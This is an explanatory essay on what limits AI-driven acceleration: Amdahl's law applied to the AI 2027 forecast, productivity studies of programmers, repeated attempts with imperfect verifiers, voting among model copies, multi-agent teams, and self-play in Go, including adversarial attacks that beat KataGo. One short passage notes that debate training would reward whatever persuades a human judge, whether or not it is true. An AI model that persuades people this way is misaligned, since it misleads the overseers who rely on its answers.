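Much of the argument over Amdahl's law and AI has been about AI 2027, a forecast that the AI Futures Project published in 2025. It estimates how long human researchers would need to get from one milestone to the next without more computing power, then divides that time by how much AI would speed up the research. One milestone is a "superhuman AI researcher", which can do the job of the best human researcher faster and cheaply enough to run in many copies. It would speed up progress 25-fold. Humans alone would need 19 years to get from there to the next milestone, an AI vastly better at research than any person. At 25 times the speed, the same work would take about nine months, or less if the speed-up grows along the way. Later milestones would bring speed-ups of 250-fold and 2,000-fold.

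*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* argues that speed-ups this large require AI to accelerate almost every part of the work. AI research also includes collecting data, designing tests, managing training runs and checking safety, and AI will find some of these harder than others. In the discussion below the post, its author gives an example with 200 activities, each making up at least 0.1% of the workload. If AI can't speed up ten of them, at least 1% of the work takes as long as before, so overall progress can be at most 100 times faster.

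The forecasters had already answered one version of this objection. Suppose that running experiments takes half of researchers' time and that AI doesn't make it faster. Amdahl's law limits the speed-up to a factor of two if the list of steps is fixed, but better judgement can shorten the list. If AI chose experiments from which researchers learned three times as much, progress could triple with no experiment running faster. The critic replied that this works when progress depends on only two things, whereas AI research depends on many, and good choices in one can't make up for slowness in all the others.

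A reply from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, proved more persuasive. He pointed out that the milestones refer to the AI's weakest relevant skill. A superhuman AI researcher must by definition outperform human researchers at any task that would otherwise hold up the work, so there can't be ten activities in which it is no help. Another reply added that such systems would be much faster than people. If they were only as good as people at the ten activities but did them 30 times faster, the limit in the critic's example would rise from 100 to 3,000.

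The critic accepted this in *Updates from Comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* and withdrew his claim that Amdahl's law would limit progress once AI had reached each milestone. But he noted that milestones defined so broadly might take longer to reach. The reply therefore shows that the forecast is consistent, but not that it is likely. It assumes a system with no weak part, and much of the disagreement is over how soon anyone could build one.

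The reply also covers only work that AI can do. An experiment that needs a thousand chips for a week will still take a week, however we define a superhuman researcher. One of the forecast's defenders agreed that computing power could be a serious bottleneck, but thought that better judgement about experiments could make the same hardware more than 100 times as useful. The defender estimated that the best employee of an AI company is perhaps ten times better than the median one at using computing power. An AI ahead of the best employee by twice that gap, or two factors of ten, would then be 100 times better than the best employee. The defender asked whether the ceiling on such judgement is that high, and saw no sign of gains slowing within the human range. As the coin example showed, though, a wide human range is little evidence of how much room there is above it.

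### What happened when programmers sped up

Software companies provide some of the best measurements of what happens when one part of a job speeds up. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of doubling engineers' output within a year. The company measured output in pull requests, which are sets of code changes that developers submit for review before adding them to the product. It supplied records on 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests but took no part in the analysis.

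The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09, but not all of this increase was due to AI. He et al. compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and used coworkers' output in the same months to account for changes that affected everyone. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by a factor of 1.46 at the level of use reached by April 2026. The exact size is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. Estimates of the average effect of adopting AI ranged from about 14% to 42%, depending on the statistical method. The gain was much larger in newer code than in code from before 2022, where it was small enough to be due to chance.

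Review became the bottleneck because the company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many pull requests as before with only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. Pull requests that the company labelled as written by AI took about 20% longer to get from their first human review to approval than others of similar size by the same author. He et al. found no increase in rounds of review for these pull requests, but *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code went through 11.8% more rounds than human-written code.

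The company kept up mainly by having AI do more of the reviewing:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Code that passes review still has to become a product. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of adopting three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

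| Stage | Output relative to no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before with human effort. If the earlier stage produces A times as much and human effort stays the same, the later stage's output grows by a factor of

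[θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here θ measures how much the later stage depends on the earlier one. At θ = 0.8, a 1% increase in the earlier stage's output raises the later stage's by 0.8%. The parameter σ measures how easily extra code can make up for limited human effort. At σ = 0.5, the formula becomes Amdahl's law, with θ in place of p and A in place of s. Demirer and colleagues estimate that σ is only 0.25, so the bottleneck is tighter. With θ at 0.8, unlimited code could raise output at most fivefold under Amdahl's law, but only 1.7-fold if σ is 0.25.

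That limit assumes that developers don't use the time they save on writing code to do more review. Demirer and colleagues call this a significant simplification, and doing so would raise the limit. Counting releases may also understate the gain, since one release can contain more improvements than another. But the extra software doesn't seem to have found many users. In their data from four app marketplaces, new apps became more common from mid-2025, yet total use of apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of the four. The new apps might be worse, or people might need time to discover them, and the data don't show which. The study covers little of the software that companies build for their own use. It also relies partly on internal data from Microsoft, which owns GitHub and sells some of the tools, though academic economists did the analysis.

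Both studies measure people who use AI for part of their work. A system as good as the best humans at every stage, including review, would face fewer of these bottlenecks. The company that He and colleagues studied has already moved some way in that direction, but its experience so far doesn't show whether AI can take over review safely. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But that measure misses service failures and code that works today but will be hard to change later.

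## What many copies and repeated attempts add

A company that has trained one expert system can run a thousand copies of it on a thousand separate jobs at once. It is less obvious whether a thousand copies can do a single job better than one copy. They might each attempt the whole job so that someone can keep the best result, pool their answers by averaging or voting, or divide the job among themselves.

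### Trying many times and keeping the best

Suppose a model has a chance p of solving a problem in one attempt, and its attempts succeed or fail independently. Each attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each attempt independently has a 2% chance of being right, ten attempts have an 18% chance of including a right answer, and 100 attempts have an 87% chance. A hundred copies working in parallel can make 100 attempts in the time one copy takes to make one. But on average only two of the 100 answers will be right, so an answer picked at random is still right only 2% of the time. Choosing a right answer 87% of the time requires a verifier that can tell right answers from wrong ones.

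*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) tested repeated attempts on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real problems in open-source software, using each project's own tests to check the solutions. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt each and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt result at the time was 43%. Five attempts per problem with the DeepSeek model also cost less than one attempt per problem with Claude 3.5 Sonnet ($10.80 in total, compared with $51) and solved more of the problems (29.6%, compared with 26.7%).

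With a 15.9% chance on every problem, the DeepSeek model would have solved almost 99% of them with 25 attempts at each. Its chances must have varied a lot between problems, which makes extra attempts less useful. For example, a model with a 4% chance on half the problems and no chance on the rest also averages 2%, but 100 attempts at each would solve only 49% of them, and no number of attempts would solve more than half. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains that the failure rate on any one problem shrinks exponentially with more attempts, as in the formula, but the average over a whole set improves much more slowly because it includes some very hard problems.

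### When the verifier makes mistakes

Brown and colleagues also tried choosing answers without a reliable verifier on MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems. A small Llama model found the right answer at least once on 82.9% of the problems with 100 attempts at each, and on 98.4% with 10,000. They then chose one answer per problem by a vote, by the scores of a second model trained to judge answers, or by both together. The largest increase in the share of problems answered correctly, going from 100 to 10,000 attempts, was from 40.5% to 41.4%.

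Program tests are more useful than a vote but make mistakes too. In SWE-bench Lite, 11.3% of the problems had tests that could both pass and fail the same code. Rejecting a right answer wastes an attempt, which more copies can make up for. Accepting a wrong one does lasting damage. Suppose the owner keeps generating answers until the verifier accepts one. If it accepts right answers with probability T and wrong ones with probability F, the chance that the accepted answer is right is

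pT / (pT + (1 − p)F).

This formula doesn't include the number of attempts, so more attempts can't raise the chance that an accepted answer is right. If 2% of attempts are right (p = 2%) and the verifier accepts every right answer and 1% of wrong ones, an accepted answer is right 67% of the time. If the verifier accepts 5% of wrong answers, that falls to 29%.

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) made this argument and tested it on two sets of programming problems. Weaker models were more likely to write wrong programs that passed the tests, so no number of attempts would let them match one attempt by a sufficiently strong model. When wrong answers carried a penalty, the best number of attempts was often below ten. The argument also applies to the 56% in *Large Language Monkeys*, where the same tests selected and scored the programs, so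 any wrong program that passed counted as a success.

Checking each answer several times doesn't necessarily help. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) gives an example in which a model is right 40% of the time. The verifier always accepts 90% of the right answers and always rejects the other 10%. Of the wrong answers, 60% are convincing and have a 75% chance of passing each check, while the rest have a 5% chance. After one check, 56% of accepted answers are right. If answers are instead accepted by a majority of a large number of checks, the convincing wrong answers almost always pass, and the share of accepted answers that are right falls to 50%.

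### Unsolved problems in mathematics

A proof checker is close to a perfect verifier. Epoch AI used one in September 2026 to test whether AI could solve open problems posed or popularized by the mathematician Paul Erdős. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) reports that Bloom, who runs a website that catalogs these problems, chose 68 conjectures that he considered interesting, difficult and worthy of a paper in a high-level journal if a human solved them. A model had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. It got one attempt at each, with limits of $300 and 72 hours.

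GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, and four other models from OpenAI and Anthropic solved none. The researchers then gave Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and varied setups, which brought its total to five.

| Conjecture | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
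| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others, with two to five attempts each | Unsolved | 0 of 172 | |

The benchmark run cost roughly $20,000, or $10,000 per solution. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, so the three further solutions cost about $67,000 each. One of the three came from a single longer attempt rather than from repetition. Astra disproved conjecture 1 in the benchmark run for $405, but the researchers left this out of the score because it exceeded the spending limit. Astra's prices were unpublished at the time, and the researchers' stand-in prices let it spend nearly twice the intended amount.

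The 172 failures don't show that the other problems are out of reach. If every attempt had a 1% chance of success, there would still be about an 18% chance that all 172 failed. More attempts won't help if the true chance is zero, but if it is 1%, 100 attempts at each problem would solve about 63% of them, at a cost of up to $30,000 per problem under the limit of $300 per attempt.

Success also required writing the proof in Lean, which can be a huge job in itself. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) cites an 18-page AI proof of another Erdős problem that took 1.2 million lines of Lean. Astra may therefore have failed in some cases because it ran out of money before it could finish writing a sound argument in Lean.

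By October 29, the number of conjectures solved by anyone had risen to 17, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions were among the more than 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. It is unclear how much of this progress came from better models and how much from more attempts. Epoch AI had noted in September that AI companies disclosed little about how they got such results.

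### Averaging and voting

Often there is no verifier. If 100 copies estimate next year's sales of a product, nobody can tell which estimate is best until the year is over, but whoever runs the copies can average the estimates.

How much this helps depends on whether the copies make the same mistakes. Suppose the errors in n estimates each have variance s², a measure of their spread, and average zero. Let r be the correlation between any two errors, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always match. The variance of the sum of the errors consists of n terms of s² and n(n − 1) terms of rs². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

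s²(r + (1 − r)/n).

The second term shrinks as the number of copies grows, but the first stays.

| Copies | Variance left at r = 0 | At r = 0.5 | At r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 10% | 55% | 91% |
| 100 | 1% | 50.5% | 90.1% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 50% | 90% |

If the copies' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging their answers can at most halve the variance, however many copies there are. The typical error, which is the square root of the variance, falls by at most 29%. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) expresses the same limit as an effective team size of n/(1 + (n − 1)r), where n is the number of copies and r is the correlation. This approaches 1/r as n grows, so at r = 0.5 a million copies are worth about two independent experts.

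One experiment tested averaging on ten small open models' rough numerical estimates, such as how many piano tuners work in a city. On average, 87% of a model's squared error was common to all its copies. Averaging five copies reduced the typical error by about 6%, and averaging 30 did barely better. Averaging five different models helped much more, giving an error 26% below that of their average member and below that of the best one. About a quarter of the benchmark's reference answers were implausible, but averaging copies helped little even when those questions were excluded.

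Voting can't remove mistakes that the copies share. When Fortuna and Bertalanič gave 13 models grade-school mathematics problems, a single copy was right on 34% of them, and at least one of 30 copies was right on 54%, but increasing the number of voters from two to 30 raised accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points. Most of these models had to answer without reasoning first. The two that reasoned first gained 7.2 and 2.8 points from a vote of 30 across five benchmarks, presumably because different lines of reasoning go wrong in different places. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) cites an earlier experiment in which voting over several lines of reasoning added 17.9 points on grade-school mathematics problems.

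A majority vote among different models can score lower than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models took a multiple-choice test. The majority vote scored 84.3%, while the best model scored 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, which the paper takes as a sign that the group knew far more than its vote showed. This is weak evidence, because with four options per question, at least one of 15 random guessers would be right 98.7% of the time.

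The problem may get worse as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated among accurate models and among models from the same developer.

### Dividing the work

Instead of all answering the same question, copies can each answer part of it. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed a way to turn the work of many copies into greater skill in a single model. Their method, iterated amplification, repeats four steps:

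1. A person takes a question that is too hard for the model and splits it into easier ones.
2. Copies of the model answer the easier questions.
3. The person combines their answers into an answer to the original question.
4. Developers train the model to give the combined answer at once, and the person moves on to harder questions with copies of the improved model.

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) uses Amp(M) to mean the answer a person gives with access to model M. In this notation, step 4 trains M to imitate Amp(M). This is distillation, because the new model learns to give immediately the answers that a slower process produced.

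Suppose a model can add ten numbers. A person splits a list of 100 into ten lists, has copies of the model find the subtotals and asks another copy to add those. After training on many such sums, the model can add 100 numbers by itself, and copies of it can add 1,000 in the same way. Each round multiplies the length of the list by ten, and no person has to check a long sum. Christiano and colleagues wanted a way to train models on tasks that people can't judge directly, and reported that this method worked on algorithmic tasks. Such tasks usually have exact rules for splitting a problem, which many real tasks lack.

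Errors can also build up from one round to the next. Suppose an answer is right only if all ten of its parts are right, and the model is 99% accurate on each part. The answer is then right about 90% of the time. If the next model learns to match that accuracy and answers ten parts of a larger question, the result is right only about 37% of the time. After a third round, it is almost never right.

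Voting could prevent this if the copies' errors were independent. With three copies working on each part, the majority would be right 99.97% of the time, and the combined answer would be right 99.7% of the time, better than the model's original 99%. Accuracy would then improve with every round. But copies of one model share many of their errors, so the method needs another way to catch mistakes, such as having a person or a program check the parts.

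### When teams beat a single agent

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is the most informative study of which tasks divide well. It compared single agents with four kinds of team, which differed in whether the agents had a coordinator and whether they could talk to each other. Single agents and teams had the same tools and a matched total budget. The table shows the share of tasks completed, averaged over eight or nine models.

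| Kind of task | Single agent | Best kind of team | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +81% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | 34.7% | +9% |
| Office work | 62.9% | 66.4% | +6% |
| Command-line work | 34.4% | 35.0% | +2% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 51.1% | −2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% | −39% |

Choosing the best kind of team for each task after seeing the results overstates how well teams perform. Across all four kinds and all six tasks, the average relative change was −0.3%. The software and command-line results are also uncertain, because each configuration was tested on only 20 problems.

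The agents' logs help explain the extremes. In financial analysis, one agent could study a company's filings while others looked at the news and its operations, and a coordinator combined their findings. In Minecraft, making an object might take three steps, each dependent on the one before. A team assigned one agent to look up the recipe, another to check an inventory that all the agents could already see, and a third to make the object. The team used up its budget on messages about a job that one agent could have done alone.

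Kim and colleagues also found that teams tended to do worse on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. This suggests that agents at top-human level would gain little from teamwork. The threshold is rough, because it comes from a statistical model that predicts well under half of the variation in results. Teams failed about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as single agents. The paper's much larger figures for how errors multiplied, 17.2-fold in teams without communication and 4.4-fold in teams with a coordinator, estimate the extra work caused by coordination failures.

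Other studies with equal budgets have mostly favored single agents. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) found that one agent matched or beat teams on questions that take several steps of reasoning, and suggests that teams lose information when they pass messages. In *At Equal Inference Cost* (2026), a team of a planner, an executor and a critic had no statistically significant advantage over one agent with the same budget, and only tied with it when given two to three times the computing power.

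Large teams also spend more of their effort on communication. If every agent reads every other agent's messages, ten agents need 90 readings per round and 100 agents need 9,900. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that costs grew with the square of team size, and that performance rose and then fell as teams grew.

Many reported successes of teams of agents may come from repeated attempts rather than teamwork. In *PACE*, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) reanalyzed nine studies. Five of them compared teams with one attempt by a single agent and also with several attempts combined, usually by a vote. Teams beat the single attempt in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of those they didn't beat the combined attempts. The nine studies aren't a representative sample, since six were designed as skeptical checks of claims about teams.

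Sajjadi Mohammadabadi argues that communication can help if agents have different information, if an outside verifier checks their work, or if they are different models with different errors. But having different information isn't enough by itself. In one of his experiments, five copies of a small Llama model each saw part of the evidence for a four-way choice, and together they had all they needed. After discussion, they chose correctly 18% of the time, worse than guessing, while one copy with all the evidence was right 92.5% of the time. The copies rarely shared all their evidence with each other, though stronger models may share information better.

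Comparing designs at equal budgets is fair, but it leaves out the time that copying can save. An owner with a deadline and spare hardware can't always give one agent 100 times as long to think, but can run 100 agents at once. If the job is to search 10,000 documents for relevant facts, the agents may find some in documents that no single expert would have had time to read.

### Which tasks turn quantity into quality

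Copies help most when an answer is hard to find but easy to check, as with formal proofs and programs with thorough tests. In such tasks, a top-human system with a small chance of success per attempt could, given enough attempts, regularly do what no person has done. Astra disproved Erdős's conjecture 1, which dates from 1931, in two of four attempts. Copies also help when workers can do the parts of a job separately and combine them easily. They help least with a single judgment that nobody can check in time, such as a long-range forecast or a choice of business strategy, because averaging the copies' answers doesn't remove the errors they all share.

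Many tasks fall in between, because checking is possible but expensive. Suppose 2% of the drug candidates a system proposes will work, and a trial costs $1 million. Finding one that works takes 50 trials on average, or $50 million, even if the proposals are free. A million more copies wouldn't reduce that cost if their proposals were no better, but a system whose proposals worked 4% of the time would halve it.

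## Training against opponents

A thousand copies of a Go program play no better than one, but the program can improve by playing against copies or earlier versions of itself and learning from the results. Researchers call this self-play. Go provides the clearest case of a system that began by imitating people and became better than all of them.

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. A typical position allows about 250 legal moves, and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no computer can check every continuation. Until 2015, the best programs played like strong amateurs.

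### AlphaGo: imitation, self-play, search

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how DeepMind built its Go program, AlphaGo. DeepMind first trained a neural network to predict human moves, using about 30 million positions from games between strong players on an online server. The network predicted the player's move correctly 57% of the time.

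A copy of this network then learned by self-play. In one day it played about 1.3 million games against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself, with a reward for each win and a penalty for each loss. The trained copy beat the imitating network in more than 80% of games, a lead of at least 240 Elo points. It also played Pachi, the strongest open-source program, without looking ahead, and won 85% of the games. The best earlier network trained only by imitation had won 11% of its games against Pachi.

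The last stage was search. Before each move, AlphaGo explored many possible continuations, using the imitating network to suggest which moves to try. It judged the resulting positions both by playing the game out quickly with simple, human-like moves to see who won, and by using a value network that had learned from 30 million games of self-play to predict the winner.

| Version of AlphaGo | Elo rating |
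|---|---|
| Imitating network alone, no search | 1,517 |
| Search, judging positions by the value network | 2,177 |
| Search, judging positions by quick playouts | 2,416 |
| Search, using both | 2,890 |
| The same, spread over many machines | 3,140 |
| Fan Hui, the European champion | 2,908 |

The imitating network was far below top-human level. Its rating was 1,391 Elo points below Fan Hui's, so it would be expected to win about one game in 3,000 against him. Adding search with playouts, which used only components trained on human games, raised the rating by 899 points. Adding the value network, which was trained on self-play games, raised it by another 474. So the argument's first step, a component as good as the best humans, was unnecessary here.

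The search worked better with suggestions from the imitating network than with those from the stronger self-play network. The team guessed that this was because people consider a varied set of promising moves, while self-play had trained the other network to pick a single best one.

In October 2015, AlphaGo won all five formal games against Fan Hui, a 2-dan professional well below the world's best. Fan won two of five informal games played at a faster pace. In March 2016, a stronger version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1.

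### The loop in AlphaGo Zero

The next version did without human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe AlphaGo Zero, which began with random moves and knew only the rules. A single network looked at a position, gave each move a probability and estimated who would win. Training repeated the following steps:

1. From the current position, the program searches 1,600 continuations, which takes about 0.4 seconds.
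2. It plays a move, favoring those the search explored most, and continues for both sides until the game ends and the rules determine the winner.
3. Training adjusts the network so that its move probabilities come closer to the search's preferences, and its estimates of the winner come closer to the actual results.
4. The new network plays 400 games against the best one so far. If it wins more than 55% of them, it generates the next round of games.

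At each point in a continuation, the search follows the move with the highest value of

Q + cP√N / (1 + n).

Here Q is the average evaluation of the positions the move has led to so far, P is the probability the network gave it, n is the number of times the search has tried it, N is the total number of tries for all the moves, and c is a constant. The search therefore favors a move if it has worked out well, or if the network gave it a high probability and the search has hardly tried it.

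Suppose the network gives a tempting capture a probability of 60% and a quiet defensive move 5%. The search tries the capture first, but a few moves later the network's evaluations fall because the capturing stones are trapped. The search then turns to other moves, and by the end it has spent 70% of its visits on the quiet move. It finds a better move than the network did alone because a trap is easier to recognize once it is on the board than several moves in advance.

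Training then raises the network's 5% towards 70%. The next time a similar position comes up, the network will give the quiet move a high probability from the start, and the search can use its 1,600 continuations to explore what follows it. This is distillation, as in iterated amplification, except that a search replaces the person who combines the answers.

A loop like this could also reinforce its own mistakes, since a search guided by bad evaluations can select bad moves. The actual results of the games correct for this. Positions near the end of a game are the easiest to evaluate, because little can still change. Once the network evaluates those accurately, a search from slightly earlier positions can use its evaluations, and the network gradually becomes accurate for positions closer to the opening. DeepMind (2017) describes the improvement in each round as small, but better play also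 produces better games to learn from.

After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100–0. A larger network, trained for 40 days on 29 million games, reached a rating of 5,185 with search. Without search, the same network was rated 3,055, so training had brought it almost to the level of the program that beat Fan Hui, which was rated 3,144 and searched ahead using 176 graphics processors.

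AlphaGo Master, another DeepMind version, used the same loop but started from human games. It beat top professionals 60–0 online, then lost 89–11 to AlphaGo Zero. Starting from human games may have limited Master, but it also used board features hand-chosen by its designers, so the match can't isolate the effect of the human games.

### Predicting people better and playing worse

Silver and colleagues ran a more direct comparison. They took a network with AlphaGo Zero's design and trained it to predict the moves in human games. It then picked the same move as a professional in 54.3% of positions, compared with 49.0% for the network that had learned by self-play for three days. Yet the self-taught player was much stronger, and had overtaken the human-trained one within its first day of training. It was also better at predicting who would win professional games, with a squared error of 0.177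 against 0.207. (The paper's text reverses this last comparison, but its table of results doesn't.)

A network can predict people's moves better and play worse because people make mistakes. If most players would make a tempting but bad capture, a network that correctly predicts their move will choose that capture.

The comparison was uneven because the human-trained network learned from about 160,000 amateur games, while the self-taught one learned from 4.9 million games it played against itself. A network trained on millions of professional games might have done better, but people haven't played that many. A program can generate as many games as its owner will pay for, and the games get better as the program does.

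Self-play also keeps the opponent at a useful level, because a program that plays against itself always has an even match, however strong it becomes. If a player wins with probability p, the variance of the result is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 in an even match and about 0.01 if the player wins only 1% of the time. When nearly every game ends the same way, the player can learn little from the results about which moves were good. This happens when a beginner plays only against a champion, or a champion plays only against beginners.

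The reward also doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. The rules of Go determine the winner even if no person understands how the game was won. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many of the standard corner sequences that professionals play, but came to prefer previously unknown variations because they won games. A human judge scoring its moves would have marked down some of the best ones because they looked wrong.

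### When self-play goes in circles

A program that beats its previous version hasn't always improved. Suppose a program learns rock-paper-scissors by self-play and starts by always playing rock. Its next version learns to play paper, the next scissors and the next rock again. Each version beats the last, but the program never gets better. The only strategy that no opponent can exploit is to choose at random, playing each option a third of the time. One remedy is to train against all earlier versions instead of only the latest, since a program that faces rock, paper and scissors equally often gains nothing by settling on one. AlphaGo's random choice of earlier opponents served a similar purpose.

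The video game StarCraft II has this problem on a much larger scale. Players build an economy and an army in real time, and can see only part of the map. An early attack can beat a player who has invested everything in the economy, a strong early defense can beat the attack, and the player who invested in the economy can outgrow the defender. An AI trained to beat whichever strategy it currently faces can therefore keep cycling through the same three.

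DeepMind's AlphaStar, described in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019), trained in a league of agents. It started by imitating human games, as AlphaGo had. Its main agents then played against each other and against saved earlier versions, so they had to remember how to beat old strategies. The league also contained exploiters, agents trained to find weaknesses in the others. An exploiter didn't need to play well overall. If it found an odd attack that a main agent couldn't handle, the main agent had to learn to counter it.

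AlphaStar was rated above 99.8% of the game's officially ranked players, but this doesn't establish that it was better than the best of them.

### How a weak player beats KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) found a circle in Go that self-play had missed. Go had seemed to avoid this problem, because some researchers had argued that circles become rarer as players become more skilled, and AlphaGo Zero's rating rose smoothly throughout training.

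The researchers targeted KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learns through a loop much like AlphaGo Zero's. They kept KataGo fixed and trained a second program only to beat it. This attacker could run KataGo's network to predict its replies but had no access to the network's internal numbers. An untrained attacker would lose every game and learn slowly, so it first played early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it won.

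The first successful trick was to get KataGo to pass too early. A Go game ends when both players pass, and KataGo passed while the scoring rules still favored the attacker. The attacker won 99.9% of games this way when KataGo played without search, after training that used 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo's own. The researchers blocked the trick with a simple rule about when KataGo could pass, then trained the attacker again.

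The second trick was harder to block. The attacker got KataGo to form a large ring of connected stones, then surrounded and captured it. KataGo did not detect the danger in time. The attacker won more than 97% of games when KataGo searched enough to be superhuman, and still won 72% when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. Human experts learned the trick and used it to beat several top programs without a computer's help.

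The attacker beats KataGo and KataGo beats every amateur, yet an amateur beats the attacker, as in rock-paper-scissors. In theory, idealized forms of self-play converge on a strategy that no opponent can exploit. But real training covers only a tiny share of possible games, and may leave out the ones an unusual opponent would choose.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defenses. The first, which KataGo's developer had already adopted, was to start a small fraction of self-play games from positions with rings. The second put KataGo through nine rounds in which an attacker found a weakness and KataGo learned to defend against it. For the third, the researchers trained a new Go program with a different type of network, a vision transformer, in case KataGo's was too focused on local patterns to recognize a large ring.

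All three failed against newly trained attackers:

| Program under attack | Attack | Positions examined per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defense | Original ring | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on ring positions | New ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024, trained on more such positions | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
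| KataGo after nine rounds | Last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| The same | Separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| The same | Separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | New ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then prevents KataGo from recapturing.

The defenses made attacks harder. KataGo trained on ring positions no longer lost to the original attacker. *Beyond the Board*, the research team's summary, reports that the 65% in the second row falls to 27% when KataGo searches 16 times as many positions. After nine rounds, KataGo beat all but the last of the attackers it had met. But it seems to have learned to defend against particular rings rather than rings in general. People find the variants almost equally easy to handle, and can explain the defense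 to a novice.

Since the transformer had the same weakness, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. Self-play always provides an evenly matched opponent, but that opponent is a copy of the program and will rarely try a strategy the program hasn't already explored. The researchers suggest training against a wider population of opponents, as AlphaStar's league did, but they didn't test this in Go. This could take a lot of computing power, because finding new attacks took 18 times as much as learning to defend against them.

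The KataGo project began officially supporting transformer networks in July 2026. It described them as stronger and more efficient than all its earlier models and planned to use them for self-play too. The 2024 results give little reason to expect this change alone to remove the weakness, and only new attacks on the transformer networks could show whether it does.

A program that trains against itself can therefore perform far better on average than the best people and still make mistakes that no decent amateur would make. Such mistakes matter most where opponents can practice against a copy of the program, as they might if it trades in financial markets or defends a computer network.

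### Work that isn't a game

Self-play also needs rules that a computer can simulate, a clear winner and games that can be played quickly. AlphaGo Zero had all three. It could work out the exact board position after any sequence of moves, and it played its first 4.9 million games in three days. The same number of day-long business negotiations, held one after another, would take more than 13,000 years.

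A company could instead have copies of a model negotiate with each other, which would be fast. But the copies would learn to beat other copies, and a tactic that works on them might fail with a human buyer. Another problem arises if two copies debate and a person decides who won, because training then rewards whatever persuades that person, whether or not it is true.

Researchers have nevertheless tried to use self-play to improve language models' general reasoning. In *SPIRAL* (2025), models played against themselves in simple two-player games, including tic-tac-toe, a bargaining game and Kuhn poker, which uses only three cards. The games were zero-sum, so one player's gain was the other's loss. Training a small base model on Kuhn poker alone raised its average scores on mathematics tests and general reasoning tests by 8 to 9 points each, although the training included no mathematics problems.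 One explanation is that the game rewards habits useful elsewhere, such as working through cases one by one and weighing each outcome by its probability.

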